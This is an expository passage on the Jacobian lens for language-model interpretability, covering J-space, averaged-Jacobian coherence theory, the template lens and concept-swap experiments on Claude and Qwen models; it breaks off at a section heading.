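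A swap needs more care than steering because J-lens vectors overlap. Suppose a residual stream has three entries, the vector for "Spanish" is $v_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, and the vector for "French" is $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. Let the activation be $h = (2, 0, 5)$, which is two units of "Spanish" plus something unrelated. The activation contains no "French", but its dot product with the "French" vector is 1.2 because the "Spanish" and "French" vectors point in similar directions.

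Gurnee and colleagues therefore work with coordinates, the amounts of each vector that together make up the part of $h$ lying in their plane. With $V = [v_1\; v_2]$ and its pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$, the coordinates and the new activation are

$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $\sigma$ exchanges the two entries of $c$. In the example, $c = (2, 0)$ and $\sigma(c) = (0, 2)$.

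| | Activation | Coordinates | Dot product with "Spanish" | Dot product with "French" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 0, 5) | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| After the swap | (1.2, 1.6, 5) | (0, 2) | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| After ablating "Spanish" | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The swap leaves the third entry at 5 because it changes only the components in the plane of the two vectors. Ablating "Spanish" also reduces the score for "French" to zero, so an ablation can unintentionally affect related concepts.

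Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6 on a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Neither animal's name appears in the question or the answer, so this is good evidence that the model used the "spider" direction to reach its answer. The readout alone would not have shown this, because the lens measures average effects. As *J-Space* points out, testing whether a direction matters on a particular prompt requires an intervention.

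### The J-space

A vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The largest GPT-2, for example, would have 50,257 J-lens vectors in a 1,600-dimensional space. Almost any activation can be written as a combination of that many vectors, usually in countless ways, so the existence of a combination is uninformative.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time. They define the J-space as the set of all points that are a combination of at most $k$ J-lens vectors with no negative coefficients:

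$$\sum_{w\in S} c_w v_w, \qquad c_w \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k.$$

They usually set $k$ to 25 or less. They chose this limit by adding vectors to the reconstruction of an activation until the next one improved it less than a random direction did, which typically happened at around 25. They concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace, because adding two of its points can give a point outside it, since the sum may need up to 50 vectors. With $k = 1$, the J-space is a set of rays from the origin, one per token. With $k = 2$, it also includes the wedge between any two rays. Murphy and Brostow instead use the term for the geometry of the full set of J-lens vectors.

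The J-space component of an activation is the point in the J-space nearest to it. An algorithm approximates this point by choosing vectors one at a time. In the two-language example, the component of $(2, 0, 5)$ is $(2, 0, 0)$ and the remainder is $(0, 0, 5)$. The component accounts for 4/29, or 14%, of the squared length. In Claude models, it accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations, so most of the variance in the residual stream lies outside the J-space.

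### Comparison with other linear maps

The logit lens uses the identity matrix in place of $J_\ell$, while the tuned lens uses a trained map, $A_\ell h + b_\ell$. According to the Tuned Lens documentation, training minimizes the KL divergence between the map's prediction and the model's final output. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The map is meant to undo any rotation, shift or stretching of the representations between layers.

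| Method | Result for a middle-layer vector $h$ | Origin of the map |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $h$ | No fitting |
| Tuned lens | $A_\ell h + b_\ell$ | Training to predict the model's output |
| Relation map | $\beta W h + b$ | Mean Jacobian over eight examples of one relation |
| Jacobian lens | $J_\ell h$ | Mean Jacobian over 1,000 sequences of general text |

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens can give different results even on a linear model. Suppose two entries of the residual stream are always equal in the training text, and the output depends only on the first. The derivative with respect to the second is zero, so the Jacobian lens gives it no weight. The tuned lens's trained map could use the first entry, the second, or half of each, because all three predict the output perfectly. If it uses the second entry at all, changing that entry alone would alter the tuned lens's prediction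 but not the model's output.

Gurnee and colleagues object that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer and miss the concepts the model uses on the way. This is a drawback for finding intermediate steps, but the tuned lens was designed to predict the model's output. Its directions are also causally relevant. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the features that most influence the tuned lens's output also influence the model's.

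The Jacobian lens is the only fitted map in the table without a constant term. A first-order approximation around a reference point $h_0$ is $f(h_0) + J(h - h_0)$, and the lens keeps only $Jh$. Its output ranks the tokens that the activation promotes but, without the constant term, doesn't approximate the model's final vector, even where the Jacobian is exact. For example, for $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the derivative times the input is 18, while the function's value is 9.

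Rohweder and colleagues tried to make this ranking more specific by applying Jacobians to the difference between one entity and others of its type. For Russia, they wanted words like "vodka" and "Kremlin" to rank above "Europe", which also fits Spain and Italy. The results depended heavily on the comparison group. Comparing a French person with Spaniards raises "French" in the ranking, while comparing the same person with other French people lowers it.

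### The steepest direction on average

The J-lens vector has one property that follows from linearity alone. In context $c$, let $g_c$ be the gradient of token $w$'s score with respect to the middle-layer vector, treating the divisor of the final normalization as constant. A small change $\delta$ then raises the score by about $g_c\cdot\delta$. Since $\delta$ is the same in every context, it can come out of the average:

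$$\mathbb{E}_c\,[g_c\cdot\delta] = \mathbb{E}_c\,[g_c]\cdot\delta = v_w\cdot\delta.$$

Among all changes $\delta$ of a given length, this dot product is largest when $\delta$ points along $v_w$, so to first order that direction raises the token's score the most on average. Murphy and Brostow prove the version that matches how the software computes the lens. If one adds $\delta$ at all $N$ positions of a sequence, the expected rise in the score, summed over all positions, is $N\,v_w\cdot\delta$. This holds however much the Jacobians differ between prompts.

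For the same reason, it guarantees nothing about any single prompt. Suppose there are just two contexts, with gradients $(4, 1)$ and $(-2, 1)$, whose mean is $(1, 1)$. The table compares a small step in the direction of the mean with an equally long step along the second entry.

| Change | Effect in the first context | Effect in the second context | Mean effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.100, 0.100) | +0.500 | −0.100 | +0.200 |
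| (0, 0.141) | +0.141 | +0.141 | +0.141 |

The averaged direction has the larger mean effect, but it lowers the score in the second context. The other direction works equally well in both, so someone who wanted a dependable effect would prefer it. Averaging gives the first direction because one large gradient outweighs a smaller one of opposite sign. The mean also resembles neither gradient. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) make this point about Jacobians in general in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, and observe that the average can be far from all of them.

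The guarantee has other limits. It applies to a token's score, not its probability, which may fall if the same change raises other tokens' scores by more. It holds for the mix of text in the corpus, so a lens fitted to web pages may not give the steepest direction for conversations or code. It also covers only small changes, while steering usually involves large ones.

Averaged vectors still often steer well. Murphy and Brostow tested them halfway through 19 language models, with steps as long as a typical residual vector. In 18 of the models, 92% to 100% of the 300 words they tried rose to first place among 1,500 candidates. In Qwen3-8B, only 52% did, but 98.7% did at a later layer. However, they added the vector at every position from the sixteenth onwards, which is close to the situation the theorem describes and an easier test than changing one position on one prompt.

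## What averaging keeps and what it cancels

Steering along averaged directions works on most models, so the averaged Jacobian must keep some effects that many contexts share. It is harder to tell what averaging loses, because a direction that raises a score in one context and lowers it in another can have the same small average as a direction that does nothing. In October 2026, Ostrow and colleagues published a theory of which directions averaging preserves.

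### Shared and context-specific effects

Let the lag $\tau$ be the number of tokens between source and target, and let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ from a middle-layer vector to the final-layer vector $\tau$ tokens later. Ostrow and colleagues average over $H$ lags and then over contexts:

$$G_c = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{\tau=1}^{H} K_{c,\tau}, \qquad J_H = \mathbb{E}_c\,[G_c].$$

Their lags start at 1, so the theory covers only effects on later positions, whereas the Jacobian lens also includes each position's effect on itself. Same-position pairs are a small minority, but many have high Jacobian energy, and their Jacobians contain the identity term, which is the same in every context. The theory therefore probably understates how consistent the full lens's directions are.

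The simplest version of the theory splits each Jacobian into a shared part and a context-specific part, $R_{c,\tau}$:

$$K_{c,\tau} = \sum_k e^{T\chi_k + \tau(\mu_k + \mathrm{i}\theta_k)}\,u_k v_k^{*} \;+\; R_{c,\tau}.$$

Each term in the sum is a mode. A change along the mode's input direction $v_k$ at the source produces a change along its output direction $u_k$ at the target, whatever the context. The exponential sets the size of the response, which grows or shrinks at the rate $\chi_k$ over the $T$ remaining layers and at the rate $\mu_k$ with each token. The response also rotates by the angle $\theta_k$ per token. These rates come from the study of dynamical systems, where Lyapunov exponents measure how fast small disturbances grow.

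Averaging over lags favours modes that change slowly from token to token. Over 128 lags, a mode that weakens by 1% per token averages 56% of its initial strength, while one that halves with each token averages 0.8%. A mode that never weakens but changes sign at every token averages to zero.

Averaging over contexts shrinks the context-specific part if its responses in different contexts point in unrelated directions. Ostrow and colleagues measure how related the responses are with an overlap $\eta$, which is close to 0 for unrelated responses. If the context-specific part is no larger than the strongest shared response, its average is at most $\sqrt{\eta}$ times the size of that response. With an overlap of 0.04, the average would be at most a fifth of that size.

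The condition on size is an assumption that they didn't check in language models. If the context-specific part were ten times larger, the same overlap could leave a remainder twice as big as the strongest shared response.

### Magnitude, lag coherence and context coherence

A real model may have no direction with exactly the same effect in every context, so Ostrow and colleagues also give a version that doesn't need one. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they define its magnitude $a$, lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ and context coherence $\rho_c$ as

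$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\lVert K_{c,\tau}v\rVert}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\lVert J_H v\rVert}{\mathbb{E}_c\lVert G_c v\rVert}.$$

Magnitude is the average size of the effect, regardless of its direction. Lag coherence is the share of that size that remains after averaging over lags within each context, and context coherence is the share of the rest that remains after averaging over contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1, because the length of an average can't exceed the average of the lengths. When the three are multiplied, the denominators cancel:

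$$a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v) = \lVert J_H v\rVert.$$

Suppose the output is a single number. A change along $v$ has effects of 4 and 2 at two lags in one context, and effects of 2 and −4 in another. The magnitude is the mean size of the four effects, which is 3. Averaging over lags gives 3 in the first context and −1 in the second. The mean size of these two averages is 2, so the lag coherence is 2/3. Their mean with signs kept is 1, so the context coherence is 1/2. The product of the magnitude and the two coherences is 3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1, which is the size of the averaged effect.

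This factorization is an identity, so it holds for any model and any text. It doesn't predict which directions will have high coherence. The split between the two coherences depends on averaging over lags first.

Ostrow and colleagues give a document's topic as an example of something with high lag coherence, since it affects many later words in the same way, while word type changes too quickly to have it. They use this distinction to explain why the Jacobian lens showed a concept that a Claude model had been told to concentrate on during an unrelated task. This explanation is loose because a concept can be present at many positions without having the same effect at every lag, and lag coherence measures only the effect.

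### Cancellation

The table shows some possible responses to the same change in two contexts, after averaging over lags.

| Response in context 1 | Response in context 2 | Mean size of the responses | Size of their mean | Context coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | (−8, 0) | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
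| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 by convention |

In the third row, the change has a large effect in both contexts, but the average is zero, the same as for the direction in the last row, which has no effect. A small weight in an averaged Jacobian can therefore mean either no effect or opposite effects that cancel. The averages in the first and fourth rows are the same size, but the individual effects in the fourth row are, ignoring sign, nine times as large on average, and one of them has the opposite sign to the average.

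With two contexts, even perpendicular responses of equal size produce a coherence of 0.71. For $N$ mutually perpendicular responses of equal size, the value is $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.11 for 80 contexts and approaches zero as more are added. Coherences are therefore comparable only between experiments with similar numbers of contexts.

### Measurements in language models

Every matrix stretches some directions more than others. The stretching factors are its singular values, and the corresponding input and output directions are its singular vectors. Averaging can change both. The matrices

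$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

each stretch one direction three times as much as the other, but their average stretches both by 2 and has no preferred direction.

To look for such differences in practice, Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians for each of four open models (Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B). The 96 prompts included Wikipedia articles in six languages, code, mathematics, poems and recipes. Each Jacobian ran from the middle of the model to its last block, one token ahead. They plotted the 100 largest singular values and their directions in two dimensions. The plots illustrate how far the mean Jacobian departed from the individual ones, but they don't measure how much of a typical Jacobian's effect the mean preserves.

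They tested coherence more directly by fitting the averaged Jacobian to 512 Wikipedia articles and measuring its top 50 input directions on news, dialogues, poems, contract clauses and recipes. In all four models, these directions were more coherent than random ones, and all three factors fell steadily from the first direction to the fiftieth. Directions from three other methods showed much less order. Of these, principal component analysis (PCA) picks the directions along which activations vary most, slow feature analysis picks those along which activations change least from token to token, and dynamical components analysis picks those along which past activations best predict future ones.

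Part of this result follows from the construction, because the singular values rank the directions by the product of the factors. On the text used for fitting, that product has to fall from one direction to the next. It is more informative that the order carried over to quite different text and appeared in each factor separately. The comparison with the three methods is weaker evidence, since none of them uses the model's output to choose directions. PCA did surprisingly well on magnitude, matching the lens on Qwen3-14B from the sixth direction onwards.

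The test covered only one layer per model and one fitting dataset. It also measured singular vectors, whereas the lens reads words with J-lens vectors. If $\sigma_k$ is the $k$-th singular value of the averaged Jacobian, and $u_k$ and $v_k$ are now its output and input directions, then the J-lens vector for a word with output row $u_w$ is

$$v_w = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot u_w)\,v_k.$$

This is a mixture of many input directions, so the coherence of the top 50 doesn't guarantee that the vector for "Spanish", say, is coherent.

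### The key-flip task

Nobody knows in advance how coherent a direction in a language model should be, so Ostrow and colleagues designed an artificial task where they could calculate this. In the task, three hidden variables each move around a ring of positions. About one token in five reveals the variables and the rest are blank, so a model has to retain information from earlier tokens to predict the next one.

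The researchers varied one factor at a time. Variables that keep their state for longer have larger magnitude, because each observation stays useful for more tokens. Variables that rotate have lower lag coherence than static ones, because an observation implies a different position at each later step. At the speeds tested, the theoretical lag coherence was 1 for a static variable, 0.35 for a quarter-turn per token and 0.24 for a half-turn.

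The experiment used two-state variables and a key to vary context coherence. When the key in the preceding token is +1, an observation shows the variable's true state, and when it is −1, the observation shows the opposite state. The same observation therefore pushes the prediction in opposite directions under the two keys. If both keys are equally common, these effects cancel and the coherence is 0. If the key is +1 87.5% of the time, the coherence is 0.875 − 0.125 = 0.75, and if it is always +1, the coherence is 1.

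These values are exact for a Bayes filter, which computes the best possible prediction from the tokens so far. Ostrow and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on the task and computed their averaged Jacobians. In these Jacobians, the three variables followed the predicted order for magnitude and context coherence. They also followed it for lag coherence in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

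At both layers, the transformers' context coherences differed from the filter's. They were much higher than the filter's value of 0 for the variable whose two keys were equally common, and lower than the filter's values for the more coherent variables. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may be biased toward extracting information that doesn't depend on context. A simpler possibility for the second layer is that the first block combines the observation with the key and writes the true state to the residual stream, since the true state has the same effect under either key. But this can't explain the mismatch at the first layer, where the vectors are still token embeddings.

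For transformers, the theory predicts only the ranking, partly because their Jacobians measure token scores instead of probabilities. The ranking was also noisier for the keyed variables than for the others, and several directions corresponded to the key itself or to whether the token revealed anything.

A harder test set magnitude against lag coherence. One variable was static and the other rotated, and the theory predicted how persistent the static variable had to be to rank above the rotating one. The prediction was accurate for the filter. Across 220 trained transformers, it was off by at most about 0.07 on a persistence scale from 0 to 1.

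### Recovering what the average cancels

An effect that alternates in sign from token to token disappears from an ordinary average, but it is easy to recover by alternating the weights too. Ostrow and colleagues generalize this to any frequency $\omega$:

$$J_H^{\omega} = \mathbb{E}_c\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{\tau=1}^{H} e^{-\mathrm{i}\omega\tau}\,K_{c,\tau}\right].$$

At $\omega = 0$ every weight is 1, which gives the ordinary average. At $\omega = \pi$ the weights alternate between −1 and 1, starting at −1. Effects of 1, −1, 1 and −1 at four successive lags then average to −1 instead of 0, so the direction's effect keeps its full magnitude. On the artificial task, the frequency-selective lens gave most weight to the variable whose rotation matched the chosen frequency.

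They propose using high frequencies to find information that changes from word to word, such as syntax, but haven't tried this on a language model. Syntax may not suit the method well, because its effects depend on where phrases begin and end, and those points don't recur at regular intervals.

A frequency-selective lens still averages over contexts, so it can't recover effects that the key reverses. Ostrow and colleagues suggest finding these by searching for directions with low context coherence, but they did not carry out the search. The search would also have to select for large magnitude, because a direction that does almost nothing can have low coherence from noise alone. It would only find the directions whose effects vary. To learn what each direction does, a researcher would have to group the contexts by the direction of the response and then work out what the contexts in each group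 have in common.

### The average as a regression slope

Yan and colleagues gave a different account of the lens in August 2026. They treat the average of the present and later final-layer vectors as a function $y = f(h)$ of the middle-layer vector $h$, and ask which fixed linear map, plus a constant, predicts $y$ with the smallest mean squared error. The answer is the usual regression slope,

$$W^{*} = \text{Cov}(y,h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

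Computing this slope takes no derivatives. But if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, it equals the average Jacobian exactly. This result, Stein's lemma, comes from integration by parts. If $p(h)$ is the probability density of the activations and falls off fast enough, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(h)\,s(h)^{\top}\big], \qquad s(h) = \nabla\log p(h).$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, $s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$. Substituting this gives $\text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$, which is $W^{*}$.

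For example, let $f(x) = x^3$ and let $x$ have a standard normal distribution. The average derivative is $\mathbb{E}[3x^2] = 3$, and the regression slope is also $\mathbb{E}[x^4]/\mathbb{E}[x^2] = 3$. The best line still leaves 40% of the variance of $x^3$ unexplained.

Yan and colleagues call this leftover the nonlinear error, $\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}$, which no linear map can avoid. The gap between the regression slope and the average Jacobian is a separate error, which arises when the activations aren't Gaussian. If $r(h)$ is the difference between $s(h)$ and the value it would have for a Gaussian, the gap is

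$$W^{*} - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(h)-\mathbb{E}[f(h)])\,r(h)^{\top}\big].$$

They obtain a total by adding the squares of the two errors. That is exact only if the activations have unit variance in every direction and no correlations, because the first error is in units of the output and the second is a difference between matrices. In general, when the averaged Jacobian $J$ predicts the output with the best possible constant, its mean squared error is

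$$\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2 + \mathbb{E}\big\lVert (W^{*}-J)(h-\mu)\big\rVert^2.$$

Ostrow and colleagues reject this account because transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Suppose 1% of the values of $x$ come from a normal distribution with ten times the standard deviation of the rest. For $x^3$, the average derivative rises from 3 to 6, but the regression slope rises to 152. A small share of the data can therefore make the two quantities differ greatly, though this example is extreme because cubing amplifies outliers far more than a model with normalization would.

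Even if every activation were Gaussian, the Jacobian and the regression slope could still differ, because the final vector depends on the vectors at other positions as well as on $h$. Suppose the output copies a number $c$ from another position, and $h$ and $c$ have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8. Changing $h$ does nothing to the output, so the Jacobian is 0 in every context, which is the correct causal effect. The regression slope is 0.8 because $h$ predicts $c$. A backward pass holds the other positions fixed, whereas a regression on $h$ alone lets them vary with $h$. Stein's lemma therefore connects the slope to a derivative that the lens doesn't compute.

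Yan and colleagues measured their error terms in Qwen3-8B and found that both fell towards the final layers. They use this to explain why the Jacobian lens often gives poor readings in early layers. *R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) suggests that the gradients also contribute, because errors can accumulate as the backward pass runs from the last layer to an early one. The R-lens averages derivatives as the Jacobian lens does, but computes them with the modified backward pass of relevance patching. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the Jacobian lens showed it only from layer 14.

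The R-lens also uses one fixed matrix per layer, so the limits of linear maps can't fully explain why the Jacobian lens missed "Japan". The model did already represent the concept that early. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, but *R-lens* reports that its advantage grows as models get larger, which fits the idea of accumulating errors.

### The template lens

Stein's lemma also suggests a way to estimate an average gradient without a backward pass. For a word $w$, let $y$ be 1 when $w$ comes next and 0 otherwise. If $\mu_w$ is the mean activation just before $w$ and $p_w$ is how often $w$ occurs, the covariance of $h$ and $y$ is $p_w(\mu_w - \mu)$, so the regression slope points along

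$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu).$$

Gurnee and colleagues used this method, called the template lens, to get a vector for "blackmail". The inverse covariance corrects for correlated entries. Suppose a model has two entries with unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, and only the first makes $w$ more likely. Both entries will be higher than usual before $w$, with a mean difference proportional to (1, 0.8). Multiplying this difference by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a multiple of (1, 0), which removes the second entry.

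The correction works only for correlations within the vector. Passages leading up to "blackmail" also tend to be about secrets, money and threats, and the vector can reflect these topics whether or not they make the model say the word. The template lens therefore has the same weakness as any regression on $h$ alone, and it also relies on activations being Gaussian.

A template lens needs a list of words prepared in advance. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of published lens files, includes a template lens for Qwen3.6-27B with 13,174 words and phrases, such as "ice cream" and "New Zealand". To read an activation, the lens compares the activation's direction with the stored direction for each entry, so a concept that isn't on the list can't appear in the result.

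*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* tested the template lens on 2,400 sentences that describe a concept without naming it and ask for one of its properties. For example, one sentence describes a black hole and asks for the name of its boundary. The lens's list had 38,400 entries but contained only 25.7% of the concepts. Across five models, the right concept reached the top ten for 20% to 24% of the sentences. Adding the missing concepts to the list raised this to between 68% and 81%, so most of the failures were due to concepts missing from the list.

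The directions were much worse at changing answers. The researchers replaced one concept with another inside the model and counted a success if the new answer entered the top ten and the old one left it. The template lens succeeded in 1.4% to 9.8% of trials, compared with 0.8% to 1.6% for random directions. The researchers' own method, which builds a concept's representation from the model's activations after reading its name and uses the averaged Jacobian to carry it between layers, succeeded in 16% to 59%. They also built the template lens used for comparison, so a better version might succeed more often. Still, its directions identified concepts in most cases but rarely changed the answer, as one would expect if they contain many correlates of the concept and little of what the model uses.

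### Effects and variance

The gap between correlation and effect also explains how a direction can strongly affect the output while accounting for little of the variance in a model's activations. Suppose the output is $20x_1 + 0.5x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Then $x_1$ accounts for only 1% of the variance in the activations. But a typical change in $x_1$ moves the output by about 2, compared with about 0.5 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ accounts for 94% of the variance in the output. A method like PCA would rank $x_2$ above $x_1$.

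Ostrow and colleagues prove that the variance along the directions an averaged Jacobian selects can be arbitrarily small or arbitrarily large. In their proof, one entry of the activation vector always has the same effect, while the effect of the other changes sign between contexts and between successive lags, so averaging keeps only the first. That entry can have 1% or 99% of the variance without changing the Jacobians, because they depend on how the model responds to a change in the activations, not on how widely the activations spread.

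They cite this to explain why the J-space component accounted for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. The proof makes that figure unsurprising, but the proof would have been equally compatible with a figure of 90%. The limit of about 25 vectors per activation also lowers the figure, because more vectors would account for more of the variance, regardless of what the model did with that variance.

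The 10% therefore doesn't estimate how much of the model's computation the lens captures. Some of the remaining 90% may have little effect on the output, but the rest could include effects that last only a token or two. It could also include effects that are as large as the key-flip variable's but cancel in the average because they reverse from one context to the next.

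## How the task changes what a representation does

An average over ordinary text mixes prompts that set very different tasks. A task could change an attribution by changing which representations are present while the model reads a passage or by changing how a given representation affects the output, and these two effects are easy to confuse.

The Jacobian lens applies the same matrix in every context, so its readout of a passage can differ between two tasks only if the activations differ. To compare a representation's effects, a researcher instead has to make the same intervention under both tasks and compare how the output changes.

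*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports both kinds of test, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The same passage after two questions

Gurnee and colleagues had the model read the same passage after two different instructions, one to predict the next word and the other to name a property of the text. The instruction has to come before the passage because it couldn't change the activations on the passage if it came after.

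One passage led up to an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens readout at any position. When asked for the part of speech, it answered "adjective", and related tokens reached the top ten at three positions. In another passage, "past" appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place, although it continued the passage in the past tense either way. Dialect, register, grammatical number and tone gave much the same result. These are only six passages, and tokens ranked below the top ten counted as absent, but the model was clearly using properties whose names did not appear in the readout.

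A larger experiment suggests how this is possible. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. They measured how strongly "python" appeared in the lens. They also used a probe, a direction that separates real Python from other code, with its J-space component removed so that it measured only what the lens's vectors leave out. Across four such properties, with 24 examples each, the instruction typically raised the property's name in the lens by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one, while text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six. A real past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six, yet "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. The task can therefore change whether a property's name appears in the lens while the model's underlying representation of the text stays much the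 same.

Some of the task's influence may be simple priming. When the researchers had the model copy an unrelated sentence, a concept appeared in the readout almost as often when the prompt only mentioned it as when the prompt told the model to concentrate on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, while calling it irrelevant made it appear less often. Priming can't fully explain the adjective example, because the question mentioned parts of speech but not adjectives.

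In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, Nanda (2026) was surprised that such instructions worked at all and had no good explanation for how they worked. Nanda's team had moderate success reproducing the effect in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

### The injected "lightning"

Gurnee and colleagues told the model that they might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. When they injected nothing and started the reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". When they added the J-lens vector for "lightning" at every token of the user's message, the model said "lightning" where the reply named the thought, but not earlier. Across 100 concepts, the model reported the injected one in most trials.

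The same change at the source thus had very different effects at different target positions, but its effect on the score for "lightning" may have been the same at each one. Suppose the injection raises that score by 3 throughout the reply. Where "lightning" scored 10 below its only competitor, its probability rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, which nobody would notice. Where it scored only 2 below, its probability rises from 12% to 73%. Most words in a reply are easy to predict from the words before them, but the name of an unknown thought is not, so an equal increase in score at every position could produce the same pattern.

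The effect depends on using the right direction. The researchers computed a vector for each concept from the model's activations as it prepared to talk about that concept, then split it into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component had only 6–7% of the variance. They tested both parts on a task in which the model thinks of an item, such as a sport, and then names it. Swapping one item for another along the J-space components put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for remainders scaled to the same size. The 5% disappeared when the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values. The gap is striking even though J-lens vectors have an advantage in this test, because averaging selects them for their effect on the model's output.

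### Swapping Spanish for French

The language swap is a better test of whether the task matters, because the concept is present under every task. The table gives the full results for the Spanish passage described earlier.

| Task | Original answer | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
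| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it had a French sentence inserted) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the first four kinds of answer changed to match the swap on essentially every trial, while the last two hardly changed. But the language's name appeared in the readout about equally often for every task. Finding "Spanish" in a readout is therefore weak evidence that the model is using it for the current task.

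However, Gurnee and colleagues made the swap only at the question's tokens. The passage's activations were unchanged, so attention heads could still get information about the language from them when the model continued the text. The result doesn't rule out that the "Spanish" direction within the passage helps the model continue it.

A second experiment applied the swap at every position. The model was given text with line breaks at a regular width, which it can continue correctly only by tracking the number of characters per line. When it only had to continue the text, no numbers appeared in the readout, and the swap, which changed counts in the forties to counts in the sixties, didn't move the line break. When asked for the width, the model output "46". Numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions, and the swap changed the output to "65". When asked for the first letter of the width,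 the model output "F", and the swap changed this to "S". Results on eleven passages were similar.

This experiment avoids the problem with the Spanish test but has another. If the model has no number vectors active while it continues the text, there is almost nothing to swap, so the line break would probably stay in the same place anyway. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the task changes which representations are present than that it changes what a representation does.

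The clearest change in effect comes from a test using a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implies France without naming it. The researchers asked the model to name either that country or a different one, and removed the "France" vector. Removing it in late layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. Removing it in the early layers of the workspace, the middle band of layers where readouts are meaningful, barely affected naming but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Removing another concept of the same kind had a much smaller effect.

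The J-lens vector for "France" raises the score for "France" on average, but in the avoidance task its presence in those layers lowered it. Context coherence measures this kind of disagreement between contexts.

### One concept in several operations

If a representation has a general role, different operations should be able to use it. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping "France" for "China" in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. The same swap changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia.

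They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four operations for each category and twelve swaps per operation. The new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101, or 53%. Success varied widely by category. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, month and animal swaps in a combined 34 of 96, and number swaps in none.

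Success was more likely when the original concept's vector was already strongly aligned with the activation. Countries had the strongest alignment and number words the weakest. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that differ from the J-lens vectors for their names. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the failures with numbers don't show that the model lacks a general representation of them.

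Nanda's review raises an alternative explanation for the successes. Suppose the vector for a capital is the vector for its country plus a fixed "capital" direction. Then

$$v_{\text{Beijing}} - v_{\text{Paris}} = v_{\text{China}} - v_{\text{France}},$$

and swapping the countries directly raises Beijing relative to Paris. No later operation has to read the country and look up its capital.

Gurnee and colleagues have evidence against the explanation that swapping the unstated intermediate works only because its vector contains part of the answer. They used a related set of 50 two-step questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping the intermediate changed the answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Under that explanation, it should take effect at the same depth as swapping the answer itself, but it took effect about 17% earlier. Nanda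 accepts this evidence for Claude. In Qwen, however, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs like France and Paris. The explanation could therefore still hold for Qwen, and perhaps for some of the country swaps in Claude, since the timing test used different prompts.

An experiment on repeated choices is harder to explain this way. The prompt showed the model a series of choices between A and B, ending with A, and said that the last outcome had made it happy or sad. At the final full stop, the readout contained words like "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Swapping the two sets of directions flipped the model's choice. After a history ending in B, "repeat" would mean choosing B, so it isn't a version of the letter A. Nanda had no good alternative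 explanation.

### Removing J-space content

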